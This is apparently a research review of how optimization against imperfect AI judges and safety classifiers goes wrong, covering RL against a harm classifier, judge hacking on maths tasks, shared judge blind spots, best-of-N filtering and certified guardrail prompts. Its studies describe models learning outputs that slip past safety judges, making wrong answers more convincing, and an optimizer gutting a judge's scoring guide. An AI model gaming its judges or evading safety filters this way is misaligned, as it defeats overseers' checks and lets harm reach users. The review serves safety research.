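When the reward was a probability, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, and the share rose in nine. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in ten of the 11. When the reward was yes-or-no, the amount rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, which meets the criterion for escape.

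In the first run of the table, the harm that Jev passed fell by 64% and the harm that it noticed fell by 72%, so passed harm made up a larger share of what remained. This rise doesn't show that the model was moving towards Jev's blind spot, because the share would also have risen if training had removed only the harm that Jev noticed. It does support the claim that the errors left after optimization lie disproportionately where the estimate is too lenient. Someone who relied on the 11.2% miss rate from before training would often underestimate the share of the remaining harm that Jev was passing.

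The same figures are evidence against the stronger claim that optimizing against a flawed judge must raise total harm. By Qwen3Guard's labels, total harm fell in every run, even in the two that met the criterion for escape. The models gave harmful answers so often before this training that using a judge that caught most of them could greatly reduce the total. This reduction also makes escape easy to overlook. The original Llama model complied with 29% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the two yes-or-no models complied with 16% and 17%, so a developer who looked only at this benchmark would have accepted the yes-or-no reward.

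### Why a hard cut-off is worse

The yes-or-no reward is the same for an answer with p = 0.49 as for one with p = 0.001, so once an answer is inside the estimated limit, moving it further in earns the model no more reward. The probability reward keeps rising as the answer moves further inside the limit, so it pushes answers inward, much as the penalty did to the optimizer in the simulated chemical plants.

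The training method makes this difference larger than it looks. For each prompt, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes the rewards of the eight answers, subtracts their average from each, and divides the result by their standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose a group contains four harmful answers that Jev flags, giving each p = 0.9, two harmful answers that it misses, giving each p = 0.05, and two refusals, which each get p = 0.001. With the yes-or-no reward, the missed answers and the refusals all score 0.94 standard deviations above the group average. With the probability reward, the missed answers score 0.88 standard deviations above average and the refusals 0.99. At this stage, both rewards make the missed answers more likely.

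Later, when the flagged answers have disappeared, a group of eight may contain six refusals and two missed answers. The yes-or-no reward is 1 for all of them, so the model learns nothing from the group. The probability reward is 0.999 for a refusal and 0.95 for a missed answer. That gap is small, but so is the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it puts the missed answers 1.6 standard deviations below the average, and training makes them rarer.

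This would explain why passed harm rose under one reward and fell under the other. In the Llama runs, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards under the yes-or-no reward, and 70–75% did under the probability reward. The correction works only if Jev gives a slightly higher p to the harmful answers it misses than to refusals. If p is equally low for both, they get the same probability reward.

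Lee and colleagues tested the yes-or-no version of Jev's reward only on Llama, in two runs, and did not test rewards with three or five levels. When they used yes-or-no verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini instead, passed harm rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but none of these changes was significant. On Llama, the rise with yes-or-no verdicts was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss did not confirm it. The form of the reward evidently matters, but the model and the topic may matter too.

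### How reliable are the outside judges?

The harm figures come from other judges, which also make mistakes, so two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of the two runs with weaker optimization. Of 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial, eight (13.3%) were harmful according to the final human labels. Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe rather than controversial, two were harmful. The researchers estimate that the other judges' count of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed was seven to nine times too high.

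The two people didn't agree well either. Their overall agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least one of them called a third of those 60 answers harmful, but they never both called the same confident miss harmful. The remaining misses seem to be borderline answers that people also find hard to judge.

The audit does not establish whether the trends are real, because it sampled only the end of training and included none of the yes-or-no runs. If Qwen3Guard overstated passed harm by a constant factor, the falls and rises in the table would be real but smaller. For example, the rises of 1.5 and 1.7 points would shrink to about 0.2.

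An outside judge can also miss harm. In two further runs, Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and kept the probability reward. Passed harm hardly changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, but when measured with gpt-oss it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the answers behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such answers as unsafe. Nobody checked these answers by hand, so it isn't certain that harm got past WildGuard, but a probability reward evidently doesn't rule it out.

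The wording of a judge's instructions partly determines where it draws the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reworded safety policies without changing their meaning and had language models judge the same AI agents' behaviour again. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation, and between 18% and 43% of all changes observed under these rewrites were in clear-cut cases. Lee and colleagues fixed Jev's questions before training so that the boundary doesn't move, but this doesn't show that it is in the right place.

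### Shared blind spots

A second safety judge would stop most of the violations that the first one lets through if their errors were independent, as the tax example showed, but judges' errors are far from independent. Lee and colleagues compared Jev with Llama Guard 3, another open safety classifier, which missed 10.9% of the harmful test answers. With independent errors, Llama Guard would have missed about three of Jev's 30 confident misses. It missed 15, and WildGuard missed 16. Together, Jev and Llama Guard would pass 5.6% of harmful answers, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent.

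Stronger models did little better on the ten confident misses with a final human label of harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught only the same one. Because the human labellers disagreed about these answers, the judges may have been right about some.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern with far more data. It compared Jev with three fast, inexpensive language models on about 5,000 judgments of essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and dialogues that people had also graded. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. Adding a second judge for Jev's uncertain cases improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. Some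 of the shared errors may have occurred because the human graders followed unstated conventions.

A second judge is more useful where the first is unsure. Among the uncertain cases in Lee and colleagues' audit, gpt-4o-mini caught seven of nine harmful answers but flagged 58% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 26%. If a system sends only uncertain cases for review, the second judge never sees the harmful answers that the first confidently passed, though these results suggest it would usually pass them too.

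Majority votes don't remove shared errors either, including excessive strictness. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say they didn't know, with language models as judges. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, the Llama model declined to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. The two models trained with a majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, had refusal rates of 85% and 95%.

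Errors about individual answers spread much less. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Errors about whole categories may therefore matter most after training, and several judges are likely to share them. Yue and Vance tested this mainly for judges that were too strict about a category. A judge too lenient about one, such as medical questions, might have a similar effect, but their experiments don't establish that.

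### Judges of correct answers

Most other experiments of 2026 used judges that assessed correctness rather than safety, because researchers can check an answer to a school mathematics problem exactly. In these experiments, a wrong answer that the judge accepts corresponds to a violation that the estimate misses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model judged its own answers without seeing the solutions and learned to give answers that it would accept. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

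The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from a simple formula. If A is the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

gap = (1 − A)F − AM ≤ 1 − A.

A model that is usually right therefore has few chances to mislead its judge. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy started at about 84%, and the gap was only 9 percentage points.

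The wrong answers also misled judges from other model families. A panel that accepted an answer only if judges from three families all agreed accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. Making the judge commit to its own solution before comparing it with the model's cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. This requires the judge to be able to solve the problem itself, and a question about harm has no single answer to compare.

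A probability reward doesn't solve this problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models using a judge's calibrated probability as the reward. The judge accepted more answers after training than before in all 11 combinations of model and judge for which Wang recorded acceptance rates. Average accuracy on new problems rose by at most 4 percentage points in the 12 combinations tested, and with the weakest judges it fell sharply, in one case from 33% to 2%. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but late in training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge still accepted about half of them, and the other judges accepted 76% to 99%.

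These results look much worse than those of Lee and colleagues, and the tasks may explain why. A chatbot can nearly always satisfy a safety judge by refusing, which is harmless and takes no skill. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem has no such option, so it can raise its reward only by making wrong answers more convincing. Optimization against an estimated constraint is probably safest when an option well inside the true limit is easy to find and the reward favours it. However, all the models that Lee and colleagues trained on Llama with the probability reward alone lost to the original model in comparisons of general helpfulness, until the researchers added a reward for helpfulness.

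A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether training will exploit it, because a lenient error does damage only if the model produces the answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model produced each kind of worthless answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in only six of those runs. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The researchers had taught the models to produce worthless answers occasionally. Without that training, such answers were too rare for exploitation to occur within 300 steps.

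Optimizers can exploit errors in the software and labels around a judge in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running automatic prompt improvement for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code assessment. In one case, the optimizer replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, and the software silently filled in 3 out of 5 for every one. Because human ratings were also close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty guide as an improvement. In another case, a wrong label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. This field report shows that such failures happen in commercial use, but it does not measure how often.

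Some training methods keep a judge reliable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models to debate each other before a judge kept the judge accurate under optimization. It also reports that debate raised the models' peak accuracy and prevented the decline that otherwise followed. But another team with a similar set-up found that the critic model learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, even as the answers became more accurate.

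## Does the problem also affect how safety classifiers are tuned and used as filters?

Many systems keep both the model and the safety classifier fixed and use the classifier only as a filter, rather than training the model against it. They generate several candidate answers, discard those the classifier rejects and return the best of the rest. Picking the best is still a search, so it can favour violations that the filter missed. A similar problem can arise earlier, when developers tune the filter on a limited number of test cases.

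### Many candidates and one filter

Suppose a filter catches 99% of violations and its errors are independent. If a system generates n violating candidates, the chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 9.6% for ten violating candidates, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. If only one candidate in ten is a violation, the system has to generate about 1,000 candidates in total to reach 63%.

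The formula overstates the risk when candidates resemble one another, because the filter tends to treat similar candidates alike. Suppose the 500 violations form 50 groups of ten near-copies, and each group passes or fails together. The chance that at least one violation passes then falls from 99.3% to 39.5%. If all 500 are copies of a single violation, it is 1%. In both cases an average of five violations still pass, but they pass ten at a time in the first case and all 500 at once in the second.

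A violation that passes the filter also does no harm unless the system returns it. Suppose the system generates 500 harmless candidates as well, and they all pass. If it picked one of the passing candidates at random, it would return a violation only about 1% of the time. If it picks the candidate with the highest score, how often it returns a violation depends on how the passing violations score compared with the harmless candidates.

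Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, make this condition precise for N independent draws. For any score t, let a be the probability that a draw is harmless, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for a harmful draw. Then

P(returned answer is harmful) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N.

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one passing harmful draw scores above t and no passing harmless draw does. If t is the highest score a harmless draw can get, a is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − b)^N. With b = 1%, this again gives 63% for 100 draws and 99% for 500. But here 1% of all draws must be harmful, pass the filter and outscore every harmless answer, which is much more demanding than a 1% miss rate.

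A simulation in the same paper shows that errors in the scores can favor harmful answers. Of all draws, 39% are harmless and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. Harmful draws have a true value of 0.2 and harmless draws 0.8, but the random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 for harmful draws and 0.2 for harmless ones. The share of harmful answers among those returned rises from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When both groups have the smaller error, the share falls to zero by 32 draws, because the harmless answers' higher true value then determines the ranking.

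With real language models the effect was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and returned the passing answer that the Beaver reward model scored highest. A separate classifier, from HarmBench, labelled 9.1% of the returned answers harmful when there was one candidate per prompt and 13.4% when there were 256. With another reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%, even though the same candidates had passed the filter.

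With 256 candidates, no harmless answer passed the filter in only 1.6% of cases, so the system returned a harmful one. In another 11.7% of cases with the Beaver reward model, and 5.3% with Skywork, a harmful answer outscored the harmless ones that passed. Generating more candidates can therefore make a filtered system safer if the reward model tends to prefer harmless answers.

A test with a different filter, ShieldGemma, helps explain why the increase was modest. With Beaver, the harmful share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Both harmful and harmless answers passed for about 39% of the prompts that got an answer, and a harmful one ranked highest in 35% of those cases. For nearly all the other prompts, only harmless answers passed, so the ranking could not affect the harmful share.

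Wachi and colleagues also tried a rule that spreads its choice over several high-scoring answers. They prove an upper bound on the share of harmful answers it returns, and this bound does not grow with N. However, the rule can't identify harmful answers that have already passed the filter, and with Skywork it returned more of them (8.7%) than taking the top answer did. The proofs assume that answers are drawn independently, so they don't cover a search that uses the filter's earlier results to choose what to try next.

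*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of selection in simulated robots. At each decision, a control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulator with deliberate errors predicted the outcome of each. The researchers then applied a filter to saved decisions, keeping only the sequences predicted to be safe and choosing the one that made the most progress on the task. When the predicted positions of objects had random errors of about 10 cm, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five sequences to 161 with 75.

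Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions in which none of the first five candidates passed. The filter chose nothing in these cases, and the researchers left them out of the count for five candidates. With 75 candidates, at least one always passed. Searching more candidates can therefore lead to an unsafe action where a smaller search would have led to no action.

Even so, more search did not make the robots less safe overall. In the main experiment, which weighed predicted safety against progress instead of filtering strictly, the share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75, averaged over three kinds of simulator error. With an accurate simulator, it fell to 4.5%. The errors therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the possible improvement.

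### A threshold tuned to a cap

Developers also have to decide how strict a filter should be. They often minimize one kind of error while keeping another below a cap. The cap is a constraint on the true error rate, which they can only estimate from a sample.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev to screen the prompts sent to a small language model. The filter blocks a prompt if the probability of harm that Jev assigns to it reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold stops more harmful prompts but also refuses more harmless ones. On 60% of their prompts, the researchers chose the threshold that let the fewest harmful prompts through while refusing at most 10% of the harmless ones. On the remaining 40%, the same threshold refused 14.0% of the harmless prompts.

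The study had only 250 harmless prompts, about 150 for tuning and 100 for testing, and the excess over the cap was four prompts. If the true refusal rate were 10%, the difference in refusal rate between two samples of these sizes would have a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, so chance can explain the gap. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also attribute it to the variability of tuning on a small set. A different mix of prompts is a less likely cause, because both samples came from a stratified split of the same set, which is meant to keep the mix similar.

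Even an ordinary sample would often lead to a breach of the cap. Suppose the chosen threshold refuses 15 of the 150 tuning prompts, and lowering it would refuse a sixteenth. By the formula for discarded residuals given earlier, the average refusal rate on new prompts is then 16/151, or 10.6%. Tuning a single threshold adds little bias, but the true rate would still exceed 10% about 57% of the time, because the threshold is set to refuse as many tuning prompts as the cap allows.

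The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set designed to expose needless refusals, so the 10% and 14% figures don't predict how often the filter would refuse ordinary users.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a filter with three thresholds, in which Jev checks the answers to borderline prompts. When they tuned and tested it on the same prompts with a 4% cap on refusals, the model answered 3.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 4.6% with a single threshold. When they tuned it on 60% of the prompts under the 10% cap, the best setting did not use the second check, and both versions performed identically on the other 40%. One split can't rule out a real benefit, but the apparent gain may have come from having more settings to adjust.

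### Enforcing the cap on separate data

The same problem appeared in fairness research well before developers tuned filters for chatbots. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that must satisfy limits measured on data, such as a maximum false positive rate for each group of people. It warns that a classifier that meets such a limit on its training data will probably violate it slightly on new data. A companion paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), shows that many goals take this form, including a minimum share of true cases found and a maximum share of decisions that change when a new classifier replaces an old one.

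The usual method uses the same data to fit the classifier and to set the Lagrange multipliers, the penalties on violations introduced earlier. A flexible classifier can fit those examples so closely that it satisfies the limits only on them. The 2018 remedy is to fit the classifier on one half of the data and set the multipliers on the other. Because there is only one multiplier per limit, the multipliers have little capacity to overfit the second half. For two versions of the method, the researchers prove that the gap between violations on the second half and on new data depends on the number of limits and the number of examples, but not on the complexity of the classifier.

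The table shows results on new data, averaged over 100 random splits. The violation is the largest excess over any limit, in percentage points. A negative value means the classifier stayed below every limit.

| Task | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error rate, shared data | Error rate, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting local crime rates | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
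| Matching business listings | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Predicting income | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Predicting reoffending | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Enforcing the limits on separate data reduced the violation by 0.6 to 3.4 points on three tasks but raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Some of that increase is to be expected, since only half the data remained for fitting the classifier. The method did not help with business listings, where the classifiers exceeded the limits even on the data used to enforce them.

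Separate data makes the estimate of the violation more reliable, but the method still lets the classifier reach the limit on that data. A developer who wants to stay within the limit with high probability also needs a margin for sampling error.

### Guardrail prompts with a certificate

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as a filter by writing instructions, called a system prompt, that tell it to reply "block" or "allow". Such a filter often provides no score to set a threshold on, so the developer adjusts the wording of the prompt instead.

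Comparing many prompt wordings creates a stronger selection effect than tuning one threshold. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts on 150 attacks and accepts only prompts that miss at most 10% of them. If every prompt has a true miss rate of 12%, each has about a 27% chance of passing the test. If the results were independent, at least one prompt would pass 99.8% of the time. The real figure would be lower because all the prompts are tested on the same attacks.

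*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods that account for this selection. Both search for the prompt that blocks the fewest harmless requests while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a cap.

The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data and counts how many attacks each one misses in a separate certification set. It then computes an upper confidence limit for each prompt's true miss rate, with a 0.5% chance of error. The chance that any of the 20 limits is wrong is at most 10%, so there is at least a 90% chance that every prompt whose limit is below the cap also has a true miss rate below it. CPS returns the certified prompt that passes the most harmless requests, or nothing if it can't certify any.

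The fewer attacks in the certification set, the further below the cap a prompt's measured miss rate must be. To be certified under a 10% cap, a prompt may miss at most 67 of 903 attacks (7.4%) in BIPIA, the larger of two datasets of prompt injections, which are hidden or direct instructions meant to hijack an AI system. In Deepset, the smaller dataset, it may miss at most 5 of 149 (3.4%).

CRISP, the other method, rewrites prompts over 20 rounds and uses the certification results to decide what to rewrite. This would normally spoil the certification set, because later prompts could overfit to its cases, so CRISP restricts the information the search gets from it. It first computes an upper limit from the training data and rejects the prompt if that limit exceeds the cap. Otherwise, it checks the certification set. If the training limit is more cautious than the certification result, CRISP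 reports only the training limit. If not, it reports a rounded result and counts the information revealed against the search's allowance, and the search stops when the allowance is used up.

Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed and then the share of harmless requests passed, both on a third set of cases.

| Model and cap | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
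| GPT-4o-mini, 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% | none certified | 2%, 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 10% | none certified | 1%, 78% | none certified | 4%, 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 20% | none certified | 14%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

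Every certified prompt stayed within its cap. CPS certified no prompt in four of the 12 settings, whereas CRISP found one in all 12. But staying within the cap could mean blocking many harmless requests. With GPT-4o-mini and a 10% cap on BIPIA, the CRISP prompt blocked 42% of them.

A single split of the data can't confirm a 90% guarantee, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 new splits of BIPIA. With the miss rate capped at 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts stayed within the cap. With a 30% cap, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all of them stayed within the cap. The miss rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half the caps, so the method is more conservative than its guarantee requires. The experiments don't show how much of the protection comes from certification, because the other prompt optimizers in the comparison maximized average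 accuracy without a cap on the miss rate.

The certificate covers only single attacks from the same source as the certification cases, not new kinds of attack or repeated attempts. Jawad and colleagues tested repetition separately with 30 BIPIA attacks in up to 100 versions each, counting an attack as missed if any version passed. Prompts from two of the optimizers without a cap each missed 80% of the attacks, one within 40 attempts and the other within 100. The CRISP prompt with a 10% cap missed at most 7%. That prompt missed 2% of single attacks, so if its errors were independent, it would have missed about 87% after 100 attempts. The sample is small, but versions of the same attack evidently tend to pass or fail together, so assuming independent errors greatly overstates the risk from repeated versions.

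## How much do safety margins and cautious estimates help?

When a developer compares 20 guardrail prompts, the simpler certification method described above requires stronger evidence for each prompt than if the developer were testing only one. A company that compares many deduction schemes can likewise use a larger safety margin. Suppose again that every scheme has a true limit of 100, and that the errors in the estimated limits are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 10. The company picks the scheme with the highest estimated limit, subtracts a margin m from that estimate, and deducts what is left.

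### How fast the margin has to grow

The company stays within the law if none of the K errors exceeds m. To hold the chance of a violation to 5%, it needs

Φ(m/10)^K = 0.95,

which gives a margin of 16.4 for one scheme, 25.7 for ten and 32.8 for 100. If the company kept the margin of 16.4, it would break the limit 40% of the time with ten schemes and 99% of the time with 100.

The margin grows slowly because large normal errors are so rare. The chance that one error exceeds m is at most ½e^(−m²/200), and the chance that any of K errors does is at most K times as large. Setting this upper bound to 5% and solving for m gives

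m = 10√(2 ln(10K)).

This margin, 37.2 for 100 schemes, is somewhat larger than necessary, but it also works when the errors are correlated. Because K is inside a logarithm and a square root, even a million independent schemes need an exact margin of only 53.2, a little over three times the margin for one.

This pattern fails when the errors have heavy tails. The table uses errors from a Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has the 1/x² tail described earlier, scaled so that one scheme still needs a margin of 16.4. The typical claim is the median amount the company deducts after subtracting the margin.

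| Schemes | Margin, normal errors | Typical claim | Margin, heavy-tailed errors | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 83.6 |
| 10 | 25.7 | 89.3 | 55.3 | 58.5 |
| 100 | 32.8 | 91.8 | 176 | none |

With normal errors, the typical claim rises as the company searches more. The highest of many normal errors varies less than a single error, so the company can predict more precisely how much to subtract. With heavy-tailed errors, the margin grows roughly as the square root of K. The highest of 100 estimates is typically about 147, so subtracting a margin of 176 leaves nothing to deduct.

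The company may not know which half of the table applies to it. The margin for 100 schemes has to cover 99.95% of individual errors, and the conformal rule described earlier needs at least about 1,950 calibration cases to set such a margin. With fewer cases, the company has to guess the size of errors it has never seen.

Margins grow even larger in continuous problems. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, observe that most methods for constraints estimated from data try to guard against errors in every option at once, so that whichever one the optimizer picks will satisfy the true constraints. If each of d variables can take ten values, the number of options, K, is 10^d. The logarithm of K is then proportional to d, so the margin in the formula above grows as √d. A standard margin for constraints on sample averages grows at the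 same rate.

A safety margin can be much larger than necessary when a limit must hold throughout a region that contains most possible outcomes. For example, a weighted sum of independent standard normal quantities might have to stay below a limit with 95% probability. For any given weights, the exact margin is 1.645 times the length of the weight vector. A common alternative is to draw a sphere that contains 95% of the possible outcomes and require the sum to stay below the limit everywhere inside it. With 100 quantities, the sphere's radius is about 11.2, which makes the margin 11.2 times the length of the weight vector, or nearly seven times the exact margin.

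### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian statistician might object that the margin shouldn't depend on the number of schemes. In 1994 Philip Dawid argued that a posterior distribution, which combines prior knowledge with the data, already accounts for everything in the data, so it is the same whether an analyst chose the quantity to estimate before or after seeing the results. He concluded that "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in Rasines and Young, 2020, *Bayesian Selective Inference*). Smith and Winkler likewise proposed Bayesian methods as the remedy for the optimizer's curse.

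Suppose the true limits also vary independently and normally around 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company knows this. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 14.1, and the highest of ten averages 121.8. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from the true limits and half from the errors, so the posterior mean for each scheme is halfway between its estimate and 100. For the chosen scheme, the posterior mean and the true limit both average 110.9, so the company is no longer disappointed on average.

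The posterior mean is enough for an objective but not for a constraint, because if the company deducted the posterior mean, it would still break the law half the time. It has to deduct less, for example the posterior's 5% quantile, which is 11.6 below the mean. The true limit of the chosen scheme then has a 5% chance of being lower than the deduction. This holds for every set of estimates, whichever scheme they lead the company to choose, so the overall failure rate is 5% for any K.

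The company still needs a larger margin when it chooses from more schemes. The rule corrects high estimates more than low ones, so on average the company subtracts 22.5 from the highest of ten estimates and 29.4 from the highest of 100. But it doesn't have to count the schemes, and the correction is tailored to the chosen estimate. With ten schemes, the average deduction is about 99, compared with about 97 for a constant margin that carries the same risk.

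The argument works only if the posterior uses all the data that influenced the choice. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculated the bias that arises when an analyst looks only at the winning option's estimate. There is no bias if the true values are correlated with each other to the same degree as the errors are. But if the true values have a common part and the errors don't, the losing estimates contain information about the common part. This could be the case for tax schemes if all their limits depend on how strict the courts are. In an example with ten options, a winning estimate of 3.25 implies a true value of 0.65 when considered on its own, but only 0.40 when the analyst takes into account that it was the highest.

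Whether a Bayesian estimate needs adjusting for selection also depends on how the estimates arise. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove that the ordinary posterior is correct when each experiment tests a different change to a product, with its own true effect drawn from the prior. It is wrong when a firm tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, credits a similar distinction to Mandel and Rinott. A company that asks ten advisers about one scheme and passes on only the most lenient opinion would need to adjust for that selection.

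### What happens when the prior is wrong

Dawid attributed the apparent failures of Bayesian analysis under selection to poorly chosen priors. The trouble is that an optimizer can make a poor prior much more harmful. Suppose the company still assumes that the true limits have a standard deviation of 10, but every limit is in fact exactly 100. For a scheme whose error is Z standard deviations, the rule above permits a deduction of

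100 + 5Z − 11.6,

which is unlawful if Z is greater than 2.33. This is true of only 1% of schemes, so a test on random schemes would make the rule look safer than promised. But the company picks the scheme with the largest Z, and its chance of breaking the law is 1 − 0.99^K, or 10% with ten schemes and 63% with 100.

Even this wrong prior removes nearly all of the average overstep, although it doesn't control how often the company breaks the law. With 100 schemes, the average deduction is 100.9, compared with 125.1 without a correction.

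The company could also detect this mistake, because its estimates would have a standard deviation of 10 instead of the expected 14.1. Empirical Bayes methods use such evidence to fit the prior to data. Mudd and colleagues applied two of these methods to 167 product experiments that Meta had run twice. Using a single normal prior reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 12% compared with the raw estimates. Their own method, which corrects extreme estimates less, reduced it by 21%.

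In their simulations, the single normal prior did worse than no correction at all when the true effects had very heavy tails, because it corrected real successes as if they were luck. Their method avoids this by barely changing extreme estimates. With the variances from the tax example, it would lower an estimate of 150 by only 6.7, compared with 25 under the normal prior. The smaller correction is sensible if extreme estimates usually reflect extreme true values, but it would fail to prevent the largest oversteps if those estimates usually reflect extreme errors.

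Mistakes that affect only a few options are harder to detect. Bastani and colleagues describe a treatment whose benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to unlimited data on evenly spread doses explains 96% of the variation. The optimizer chooses the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5% of the greatest possible benefit but the true benefit is zero. More data would only make a Bayesian who assumed a straight line more certain of this prediction.

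The model can also be biased even when its assumptions allow for the truth. Bastani and colleagues give an example with ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero and gives the same estimates as a normal prior centred on zero. Suppose nearly all refugees in the data went to city B, and a person's score x changes the outcome by bx in either city. The data hardly show whether the score matters everywhere or only in city B, so ridge regression splits the effect between the two explanations. It then predicts an outcome of bx/2 in city A, which is too favourable for anyone with a negative score. Sending those people to city A appears to raise the average outcome by 0.2b but actually changes nothing.

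Safe Bayesian optimization also depends on its error model. Algorithms based on SafeOpt test settings one at a time and avoid any that might be unsafe according to the estimate plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The proof of safety requires an upper bound on a norm of the unknown function, roughly a measure of how sharply it can vary. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls this requirement a severe limitation and notes that implementations usually replace the theoretical multiple with a constant such as 2. In simulations for *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), an algorithm that used this kind of shortcut broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

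### Practical methods at equal cost

Any method can reduce violations by giving up more of the objective, so a fair comparison has to hold that sacrifice constant. Thind and colleagues measured the sacrifice in their three design problems as the objective value a method gave up compared with an ordinary 90% conformal margin. They adjusted each method until its sacrifice was within 2% of a target. The largest target was C-MICL's average sacrifice at its published setting, and the smaller targets were 25% and 55% of that.

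Three of the methods change only the margin. One adds a constant, one raises the coverage target, and C-MICL scales the margin to the predicted error. A locally weighted margin depends on the gap between a high and a low estimate of the constraint. The ensemble accepts an option only if enough of its five models do, and the box keeps each variable within a range of its training values. The methods in the last two rows use ground-truth checks of options the optimizer returned and of other points near the boundary. One retrains C-MICL's error model on these checks, and the other fits a new correction to them.

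Each cell shows the percentage of returned options that violated the true constraint at the small, medium and large budgets.

| | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant margin | 44, 32, 26 | 34, 26, 20 | 41, 32, 22 |
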